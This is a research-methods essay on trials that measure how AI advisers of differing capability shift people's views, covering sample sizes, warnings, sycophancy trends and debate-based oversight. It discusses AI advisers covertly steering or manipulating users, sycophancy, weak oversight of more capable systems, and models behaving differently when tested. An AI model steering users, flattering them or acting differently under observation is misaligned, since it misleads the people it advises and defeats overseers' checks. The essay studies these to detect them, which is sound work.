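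Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for "ongoing and comparative studies". In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, makes it possible to run the model again but doesn't give outsiders any right to use it. Anthropic says the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to the number it offers. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Opus 3 remains available to paying users, and to developers on request, after its retirement in January 2026, but Anthropic has not promised the same for other models.

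The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal from some users that OpenAI go further by adopting an archive policy and publishing GPT-4o's weights.

Researchers can avoid the problem by adding an arm with an open-weight model, which they download and run themselves. Nobody else can retire or update their copy, so it can serve as a fixed reference for later trials. Suppose the frontier adviser moves people 8 points in 2026 and the reference model moves them 5. In 2028, a new frontier adviser moves people 10 points and the reference model moves them 7. Both figures have risen by 2 points, which suggests that people have become easier to influence, not that the frontier adviser's lead has grown. The reference model will seem dated by then, which could reduce its influence and hide part of the change in people.

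Some open models are particularly suitable for varying capability. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports the release of K2 Horizon, six models ranging from one for smartwatches to one with 375 billion parameters. The institute, IFM, also published the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Researchers could give several sizes or checkpoints the same post-training. This would vary capability with far fewer side effects than using any pair of commercial models. Ai2, an American research institute, began another series of fully open releases in November 2026. These models are probably less capable than the best commercial ones, so they can supplement the frontier arms but not replace them.

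### The effect of an assignment and the effect of a conversation

Random assignment makes the arms comparable, but it doesn't determine what happens in each conversation. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot instructed to be rude. A therapist assigned to it calms the conversation down, while an internet troll insults it and gets insulted back. Both are in the same arm, but only the troll has a rude conversation, and the traits that led to it may also affect his answers afterwards.

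What the trial measures directly is the effect of assignment:

average of [*Y*(frontier) − *Y*(search-only)],

where *Y*(frontier) is the rating a person would give if assigned to the frontier adviser and *Y*(search-only) the rating she would give if assigned to search. Nobody can be in both arms, but with random assignment the difference between the arms' averages estimates this quantity. It tells us what happens when people get this adviser, whatever they then do with it.

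The trial doesn't tell us which part of the conversation mattered. Suppose half the people with the frontier adviser ask about climate damage and move 10 points towards equal weight for future people, while the other half don't ask and move 4. Hearing about climate damage may have caused the 6-point difference, but people who ask about it may already care more about the future, and might have moved further whatever the adviser told them.

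To study the effects of content, Fresh and Shin recommend randomising closer to the content itself. For example, software could choose at random between two prepared points for the adviser's third reply: that a person's date of birth seems morally irrelevant, or that people have special duties to those they share a society with. The difference in later ratings would then be an effect of what the adviser said at that moment. Researchers still couldn't attribute it to a single feature of the message, such as emotional tone, because two messages usually differ in several ways.

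The same method could help detect steering. A second randomisation inside the conversation could vary whether the adviser mentions the best objection to its own argument. If people change their views much more when the adviser leaves the objection out, the omission is influencing them in a way they would probably not endorse.

Fresh and Shin also point out that comparing advisers only makes sense if each adviser stays the same throughout the trial. An update during the trial or a memory that carries over from one participant to the next would break this condition. Researchers should therefore fix the exact version, turn memory off and run all the arms in the same weeks. The analysis also assumes that one person's answer doesn't depend on which arm somebody else is in. Group discussion would violate that assumption if members came from different arms, so the researchers assign everyone in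 a group to the same arm.

### Should participants know their arm?

Participants will notice whether they have a search page or a chatbot, but they needn't be told which chatbot it is. DiGiuseppe and Robison's main experiment shows how much this knowledge can matter. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them truthfully of the economists' view. Before the discussion, each participant saw one of four screens. The table shows how far agreement with the belief, measured from 0 to 4, fell after the discussion.

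| Screen before the conversation | Fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | – |
| AI may be biased in some unspecified way | About the same | None detected |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9 to 35%) |
| The same, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40%) |

The strongest warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34 to 22 per cent. People who saw this warning wrote more and argued back more than people who saw no warning, so it changed the conversation as well as how people judged it. The unspecified notice may also have had a small effect, since the data are compatible with a reduction of about a sixth.

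In a 2026 preprint, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand found a larger reduction. They told participants that chatbots "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, these warnings cut attitude change by 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. Warning people about a chatbot's possible motive may work better than reminding them that AI is imperfect, although the two teams used different topics and mostly different kinds of question.

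A label such as "older model" might also make people discount what they read. Suppose the older and frontier advisers would each move people 8 points, but the label reduces the older one's influence by 28 per cent. The frontier adviser would then seem stronger by

8 × 0.28 ≈ 2.2 points,

which is more than the 1.6 points that Hackenburg and colleagues associate with ten times the compute. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of such a label, and it could well be smaller than that of a partisan warning. But it is easy to avoid by calling every model "the adviser" and instructing it not to reveal its name. At the end, researchers can ask people to guess whether they had an older or a newer model. Good guesses wouldn't necessarily mean that the secret had leaked, since people may recognise a better model by its answers.

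Participants can still give informed consent if researchers tell them beforehand that the study compares several kinds of help and several AI models, and that they will learn later which kind and model they had. If the trial includes arms in which the AI is known to favor one side, everyone should see the same warning that some advisers may take a side, so that the arms remain comparable. If the warning halved an 8-point effect, the trial would need four times as many people to detect the smaller effect.

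### How many people the trial needs

The size of a trial depends mainly on the smallest difference it has to detect. For comparing two equal arms, the usual approximation is

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ difference² ≈ 15.7 × *s*² ÷ difference².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The residual standard deviation, *s*, is the spread in final ratings that first ratings don't explain. The calculations here use an assumed value of 15 points, which would be correct if ratings had a standard deviation of 25 and first and final ratings had a correlation of 0.8, because 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15. A pilot study would have to check this assumption.

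Group discussion raises the numbers, since people who have talked to each other tend to end up with similar views. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in ratings lies between groups. If it is 0.05, again an assumption, groups of eight multiply the sample by

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35.

| Difference to detect | People per arm, answering alone | People per arm, after group discussion | Groups per arm |
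|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 55 | 75 | 10 |
| 4 points | 220 | 300 | 38 |
| 1.6 points | 1,380 | 1,860 | 233 |

An effect of 8 points is similar to that of models instructed to persuade. An ordinary adviser may well have less influence, so 4 points is a safer guess for comparing no AI with a frontier adviser. The 1.6-point row shows what is needed to compare a weaker adviser with a frontier one, if the difference is as small as the persuasion research suggests.

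### Is one clean control better?

One objection to four levels is that a single AI-free control is cheaper and easier to interpret. The sample sizes partly support this. If the effect is 8 points, a trial comparing an AI-free arm with a frontier adviser needs about 150 people, whereas a trial with seven arms of 1,860 would need about 13,000.

However, only the arms in the finest comparison have to be that large. Researchers could put 1,860 people in each of the smaller, older and frontier arms from developer A and 400 in each of the other four, for a total of about 7,200. They could then detect a difference of about 2.7 points between a 400-person arm and an 1,860-person arm. At the roughly $12.50 an hour that DiGiuseppe and Robison paid, participants' pay for 90-minute sessions would total about $135,000, compared with under $3,000 for the simple trial. Running 900 group discussions would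 cost much more.

More arms also mean more chances of a false positive, since seven arms can be paired in 21 ways. Researchers could name three main comparisons in advance and test each at a third of the 5 per cent significance level. That would raise the required sample by another third, to roughly 9,600 people.

The simple trial is the right choice if the only question is whether an adviser changes conclusions. It can't show whether people could have learned the same things from a search engine, but adding a search-only arm costs little. With a few hundred people, researchers should run the simple trial with that extra arm and leave out the weaker models. A weaker-model arm with 100 people would probably show no significant difference from the frontier adviser even if there was one, and readers could easily mistake that result for evidence that capability doesn't matter. The full design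 only makes sense for a team that can recruit thousands of people and wants to know how influence changes with capability.

### Outcomes and follow-up

With so many arms and measures, researchers could almost always find something that looks interesting. They should therefore preregister the trial by publishing the question, the main comparisons, the exclusions and the planned analysis before collecting data.

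The main outcome would be the 0-to-100 rating at step 4, after people have used their tools but before they meet their group. At that point the answers are still independent, so each large arm needs only 1,380 people. In the study by Li and colleagues, differences between arms before the group discussion had largely disappeared by the end of it. A second outcome, the rating after discussion, would show whether talking to other people corrects an adviser's influence.

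As in the UK trial of a persuasive chatbot, an average can hide steering in opposite directions. Before the trial, researchers should put the question to each adviser many times, in different wordings, to measure its lean. They can then register a test of whether people move towards that lean. Other outcomes would help to explain any movement:

- what participants know about discounting, including claims that are false
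- how well they can defend their view and state the best case against it, without help
- how they would divide £100 of public money between people alive today and people in 100 years
- whether they keep their view after seeing what the adviser left out.

The people who grade the written reasons shouldn't know which arm each one came from. Researchers should also report how many people left each arm after assignment. In one of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, 7.9 per cent of the people who saw no warning dropped out, compared with 11.6 per cent of those who saw the most specific warning. Orchinik and Rand judged that this difference did not explain their results. In the four-level trial, a slow adviser might drive away impatient people, and the arms would no longer be alike.

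A follow-up after a month would show whether the changes last. If 40 per cent of the effect remains, as in the 2025 persuasion study, an 8-point difference between the AI-free and frontier arms would shrink to 3.2 points. The layout with 400 people in the smaller arms could just detect that, even if a quarter of participants didn't return. A 1.6-point difference between advisers would shrink to 0.64 points, and detecting it would take

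15.7 × 15² ÷ 0.64² ≈ 8,600 people per arm.

The follow-up can show whether an adviser's influence lasts, but it is poorly suited to showing whether a frontier adviser's influence lasts longer than a weaker one's. Researchers should also ask participants which AI tools they have used in the meantime, because those in the AI-free arm can use AI once they go home.

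## What a trend across assistance levels can and cannot show

Suppose a team runs the trial on future generations and finds that people's views shift further at the higher assistance levels. Better advice could produce that trend, and so could stronger steering. Write the average shift at level *k* as

Δₖ = *g*ₖ + *s*ₖ,

where *g*ₖ is the part that comes from better information and reasoning, including the participants' own, and *s*ₖ is the part that comes from steering. In the arms without an adviser, *s*ₖ covers any similar push from a one-sided briefing or a misleading web page. The trial measures only the sum, because each participant gives one answer and can't reliably say how much of her change of mind belongs to each part.

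Adding up the parts' separate effects is a simplification, because the parts can interact. A sound argument alone might move people 2 points and flattery alone 1 point, while the two together move them 6. The extra 3 points would come from the combination.

### An invented result

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose participants vote yes or no, instead of giving a rating, on a proposal to give future people equal weight. The trial has one weaker adviser, and its arms are large enough to rule out chance. The table shows how far support rises at each level and two ways of splitting that rise into *g* + *s*.

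| Assistance level | Rise in support (points) | Benign explanation | Steering explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| Search only | 4 | 4 + 0 | 4 + 0 |
| Weaker model | 5 | 5 + 0 | 5 + 0 |
| Frontier adviser | 11 | 11 + 0 | 5 + 6 |

If the benign explanation is right, the frontier adviser helps people separate the forecast behind discounting from the moral judgement, and many vote yes because they accept the forecast but reject the judgement. If the steering explanation is right, the adviser favours the proposal, describes discounting as a prejudice and never mentions that people may have special duties to those they live among.

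Countless other splits also fit. The frontier adviser's information might even reduce support by 1 point while its steering adds 12. Comparing it with the weaker adviser removes only the steering they have in common:

11 − 5 = (*g*₄ − *g*₃) + (*s*₄ − *s*₃) = 6.

If both advisers steer people by 3 points, the comparison won't reveal it.

### Adding factual accuracy

Participants also answer factual questions about discounting, economic growth and climate damage before and after using their tools. Suppose the share of correct answers rises by 5 points with no AI, 12 with search, 14 with the weaker model and 16 with the frontier adviser. Most of the factual learning then happens at levels where support has hardly changed.

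From the AI-free arm to the weaker-model arm, accuracy rises by 9 points and support by 3, or a third of a point of support for each point of accuracy. At that rate, the frontier adviser's 2 extra points of accuracy would add about 0.7 points of support, but support actually rises by 6.

Learning more facts is therefore a poor explanation of the jump, unless the last few facts mattered far more than the others or the test left out the decisive ones. Better moral argument is still a good explanation, because someone can grasp the difference between a forecast and a moral judgement without answering any more factual questions correctly.

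Researchers could test this by taking the frontier adviser's main arguments from the transcripts, having people on both sides of the issue check them for accuracy and fairness, and adding them to the briefing of a new search-only group. If support in that group also rises by about 11 points, the arguments are enough to explain the jump. If it rises by only 4, something about the conversation accounts for the difference. This could be steering or the chance to have a difficult argument explained twice.

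### Frontier advisers from three developers

If frontier advisers from developers A, B and C raise support by 11, 10 and 12 points, the increase is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's post-training. The advisers may all have given the same good argument, or they may share a bias.

Now suppose the rises are 11, 1 and −4. If the three advisers inform people equally well, *g* is the same for all of them, and the 15-point gap between A and C comes from steering. At least one of the two must then be steering people by 7.5 points or more, because two smaller effects couldn't add up to 15. The results don't show which one. A might be pushing people towards the proposal, or A might be fair and C might be pushing them away from it. We would also need to check that the advisers inform people equally well, for example by comparing the scores of A's and C's users on the factual questions.

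Disagreement between developers is fairly good evidence that at least one developer's adviser is steering people, but agreement is weak evidence that none is, because models from different companies often have similar leanings. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire answered by candidates for the Swiss parliament. All 66 fell in a narrow region to the left of the parliament's centre, and neither a model's country of origin nor whether its weights were open predicted its position. The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another more than members of a single Swiss party did (92.3 against 88.6 per cent).

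*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models with role-played political scenarios. Seven leaned left, and the eighth, Grok, did not lean significantly either way. A team choosing three of the eight at random would get three left-leaning models about 63 per cent of the time (35 of 56 combinations).

However, a model's political lean on a questionnaire may not match its lean on the proposal in a trial. When Barmettler asked models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, five of the eight he analysed agreed most with a centrist party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, though eight models are too few to rule out a link. Grok voted no on 94 per cent of the referendums and a Mistral model on 83 per cent, whether the proposed change was progressive or conservative. An adviser that opposes most changes might reduce support for almost any reform, and researchers would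 be wrong to call that bias left-wing or right-wing.

The relevant measure of an adviser's lean is therefore its lean on the trial's own proposal. If every adviser leans the same way, researchers can detect the effect on participants only by using an outside standard, such as a deliberative poll.

### Advisers told to take opposite sides

Suppose known-lean arms whose advisers are told to take opposite sides end 8 points apart with weaker models and 18 points apart with frontier models. The average pull of an adviser is half the gap, or 4 points for the weaker model and 9 for the frontier model. In this trial, a frontier adviser told to take a side can move people more than twice as far as a weaker one.

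This makes the steering explanation possible but not proven. If the whole 6-point jump were steering, the ordinary frontier adviser would be pushing people with

6 ÷ 9 ≈ 67 per cent

of the force of an adviser told to argue. That is a lot for an adviser with no such instruction. Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from models behaving naturally, although Potter and colleagues did. If the frontier advisers had ended only 4 points apart, with an average pull of 2, it would have been hard to believe that an ordinary one had steered people by 6.

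Not all of the 9 points come from steering, because an adviser told to take a side can still give good reasons. The weaker model may also have a smaller effect partly because it plays its assigned role less well. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the range of political positions models expressed across 200,000 assigned personas varied substantially with model size and family.

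One side may also be easier for a model to argue than the other. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models were more persuasive when arguing for positions they already favoured, although the judge was also a model. An 18-point gap could therefore come from rises of 20 and 2 points, or from a rise of 13 and a fall of 5. Researchers should report the change in each arm as well as the gap.

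How much an adviser steers people depends on both how persuasive it can be and how strongly it leans. Suppose ordinary advisers push with a quarter of their full force. The weaker model then steers people by 1 point and the frontier model by 2.25, so greater persuasive ability adds only 1.25 points to the jump. If the frontier model instead leans more strongly, pushing with half its full force, it steers people by 4.5 points, and the gap between the models adds 3.5 points to the jump.

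There is some evidence that leanings grow with capability. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked models to rate how wrong people's behaviour was in 116 short descriptions and compared their answers with a survey of Americans. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the American average. They tended to give less weight to loyalty and authority and more to harm, fairness and liberty. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, and a difference from the average American isn't necessarily a mistake. But a frontier adviser could steer people more than a weaker one simply because its leanings are stronger.

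### Five patterns

A trial with more than two models could produce trends of several shapes. The table shows hypothetical increases in support with each of five advisers, ordered from least to most capable.

| Pattern | Rises in support | Explanation without steering | Explanation with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | The weakest model already supplies everything useful | All the models share a lean and push equally hard |
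| Steady rise | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | Explanations and arguments keep improving | Persuasive ability or the lean keeps growing |
| Levelling off | 3, 7, 9, 10, 10 | The models run out of relevant points to make | Nearly everyone who can be swayed has been |
| Sudden jump | 4, 5, 5, 11, 11 | A model becomes able to explain a decisive distinction | New post-training introduces a lean |
| Reversal | 4, 7, 9, 6, 3 | Better models correct an error that weaker ones spread | Newer models lean the other way |

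A flat trend shows that the effect does not change from model to model, but the steering could still be substantial in all of them. For example, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave users more considerations in favour of their position than against it, but found no significant trend in sycophancy by release date since 2024. A flat trend can also result from two opposite trends that cancel out. If *g* rises from 5 to 8 while *s* falls from 0 to −3, the total stays at 5.

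A steady rise may be the hardest pattern to interpret because both explanations predict it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models with the same post-training were more persuasive and also more accurate. A trend can also level off for a reason unrelated to the advice. If most participants already support the proposal or refuse to consider it, even the best adviser will soon have no one left to persuade.

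Jumps and reversals are easier to investigate, because researchers can look for what changed between two particular models. They can compare the two models' answers, measure their leans and check what the developer has published about their training. If they can add a model released between the two, they can also find out whether the change was sudden.

### Spacing between the levels

The four assistance levels are ordered but not evenly spaced. If researchers number them from 1 to 4 and fit a straight line to the rises of 2, 4, 5 and 11 points, the slope is 2.8 points per level. That slope has no useful meaning, because adding a search engine, adding a chatbot and improving the chatbot are different changes, and nobody knows what a fifth level would be.

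A capability slope is the change in the outcome for each unit of model capability. It should be estimated from only the arms with models, because the AI-free and search-only arms have no position on a scale of model capability. Those arms are still needed to show what people can do without an adviser.

Even among models, the apparent shape depends on the scale. Suppose three models score 20, 24 and 48 on a capability test and raise support by 4, 5 and 11 points. The second increase in support looks like a jump, but the slope is constant:

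(5 − 4) ÷ (24 − 20) = (11 − 5) ÷ (48 − 24) = 0.25.

On an easier test, the same models might score 70, 84 and 90. The slope would then rise from about 0.07 between the first two models to 1 between the last two, and the jump would reappear. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, and they should have little confidence in a trend that appears on only one of several reasonable scales.

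Two models can't show the shape of a trend, because a straight line, a plateau and a reversal can all pass through the same two points. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in three generations of Google's Gemini models and found average scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48. The differences were small, but a team that tested only the first two generations would have concluded that sycophancy was increasing, and a team that tested only the last two would have concluded that it was falling. Comparing the first with the third would have shown no significant difference.

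More models also help to separate capability from post-training. Suppose post-training makes each model's effect vary by about 2 points (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to capability. The difference between two models then varies by about

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points,

even if capability has no effect. Recruiting more participants wouldn't reduce this variation, since it comes from the choice of models. Several models from the same family, with the same post-training, would.

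Published findings conflict on whether larger models are more sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one earlier study which found that both larger size and training to follow instructions made models more sycophantic. It cites another, with 17 models, which found that post-training increased sycophancy but larger models resisted it better. If researchers disagree about the direction of the trend for a behaviour they can test automatically, a trial with people and two or three advisers won't settle it for steering.

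### Oversight as the capability gap grows

People's ability to judge advice matters too, and it will probably improve much more slowly than the advisers do. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled the effect of a widening capability gap between an overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play games in which one model, called Houdini, tries to get away with something and another, called the Guard, tries to stop it.

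Each model receives separate ratings for playing each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the ratings are *H* and *G*, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400)).

The Guard wins half the time when its rating equals Houdini's, and about 9 per cent of the time when Houdini is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues then relate a model's skill in each role to its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They propose that skill stays flat until the model can play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and goes flat again once extra ability brings no benefit. In noughts and crosses, for example, skill reaches an upper plateau because two perfect players always draw.

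In Debate, one of their four games, two models defended opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model judged which was right. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This held for three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, results changed little with the capability of either the judge or the debaters. Engels and colleagues consider the result promising because it suggests that a good judge could cope with very persuasive debaters.

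They also estimated how often oversight would succeed when the system was 400 points ahead of the original overseer in general ability, with intermediate models helping to bridge the gap. The estimate was 51.7 per cent for debate and 9.4 to 13.5 per cent for the other three games. But a judge who tossed a coin would be right in 50 per cent of debates, so 51.7 per cent is barely better than no oversight.

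### Does the debate result apply to advice?

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested both debate and advice from a single consultant. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, but the consultant's skill made no apparent difference. In a debate, greater capability helps the side defending the truth as well as the side attacking it, which may be why stronger debaters did not mislead judges more often. An ordinary adviser has no opponent, so when it becomes more persuasive, nobody else becomes better at pointing out its mistakes.

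Debate has also done better in experiments with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 68 people with strong views about Covid-19 judged whether claims about it were true. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. After a conversation with a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the right or the wrong answer at random, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

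The single adviser often changed participants' answers whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, though it was somewhat more persuasive when it argued for the right one. When participants started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, they switched in 75 per cent of sessions. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they abandoned the right answer in 51 per cent.

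Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found much the same with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. After arguments from one adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a drop that could easily be chance. But the debate group started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Calculating roughly from the percentages, it had only about 92 people, too few to show that their final score was better than guessing.

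Carro and colleagues also found that results for people and for models can differ. Debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge, but most of the other models they tested did not improve significantly, and some became less accurate. Engels and colleagues used only models as judges, so their curves may not describe people.

In both experiments with people, a single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, a weakness that Recchia and colleagues also saw in earlier debate studies. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models instead argued for their own answers. Adding a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer, improved the judge's accuracy in three of five combinations of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting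 them. Most of the benefit came from the first critique.

These were coding and logic problems with answers a computer can check. On a moral question, researchers can't measure whether a critic is better than the participants at recognising wrong answers. They could still add an arm in which a second frontier adviser criticises the first. If support rises by 11 points with one adviser and only 5 with the critic present, the other 6 points depended on the first adviser going unchallenged. That would strengthen the case that the first adviser was steering people, though the critic could also be steering them in the opposite direction.

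### When weaker models steer more crudely

So far, the weaker adviser has served as a reference for the frontier one, but the weaker adviser may also be steering people, only less skilfully. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40 per cent of the time. AI models at the time argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges found the right one more easily.

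A clumsy attempt to persuade can backfire, as absurd reasons did in the experiment by Landes and colleagues. In the invented trial, the weaker adviser's information might raise support by 9 points while its nagging puts people off and lowers it by 4, leaving the observed gain of 5. A frontier adviser with slightly better information and no steering would then produce the whole rise from 5 points to 11.

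Counting manipulative remarks in the transcripts won't solve this problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the experiments on public policy, the model had a hidden goal of winning people over to one side. When the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8 per cent without that instruction. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions. A frontier adviser could therefore use fewer obvious manipulative tactics than a weaker one and still influence people just as much.

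The difficulty of the task can also reverse a comparison. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports a test in which two models received hard maths problems with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 never followed the hint, while GPT-5.1 followed it on 8 of 100 problems. But GPT-3.5 was sycophantic on 24 to 32 per cent of an easier set. The paper suggests that GPT-3.5 couldn't construct a plausible route to the wrong answer when the problems were hard. A weaker adviser that seems unbiased on a difficult moral question may likewise be unable to make a case, so researchers should also test it on simpler questions.

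### Beyond the strongest model tested

A trend describes the models in the trial, and developers will probably have released stronger ones by the time the results appear. Take the three models with capability scores of 20, 24 and 48. If their straight line continues, a model scoring 72 will raise support by

11 + 0.25 × (72 − 48) = 17 points.

If influence levels off just above 48, the figure will stay near 11. Both curves fit the three results perfectly, so the trial gives no reason to prefer either. The straight line must eventually stop fitting, since support can't exceed 100 per cent.

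Engels and colleagues face the same problem. They use a statistical criterion to decide whether to fit a plateau to their data, but it can only detect a plateau that their models have reached. The general ratings of the weakest and strongest models on their list differ by 274 points, so their estimates for a 400-point gap go beyond any pair they tested and assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off.

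Researchers can partly check the trend by fitting it without the newest model and seeing how well it predicts that model's effect. A good prediction supports extending the trend a short way, but not to models with abilities that none of the tested ones had. A new kind of post-training could also break the trend without any increase in capability. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models, and keeping the open-weight reference model in every round, is safer than extrapolating.

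If an AI adviser behaves differently when it is being tested, the trend may not describe how even the models in the trial behave in ordinary use.
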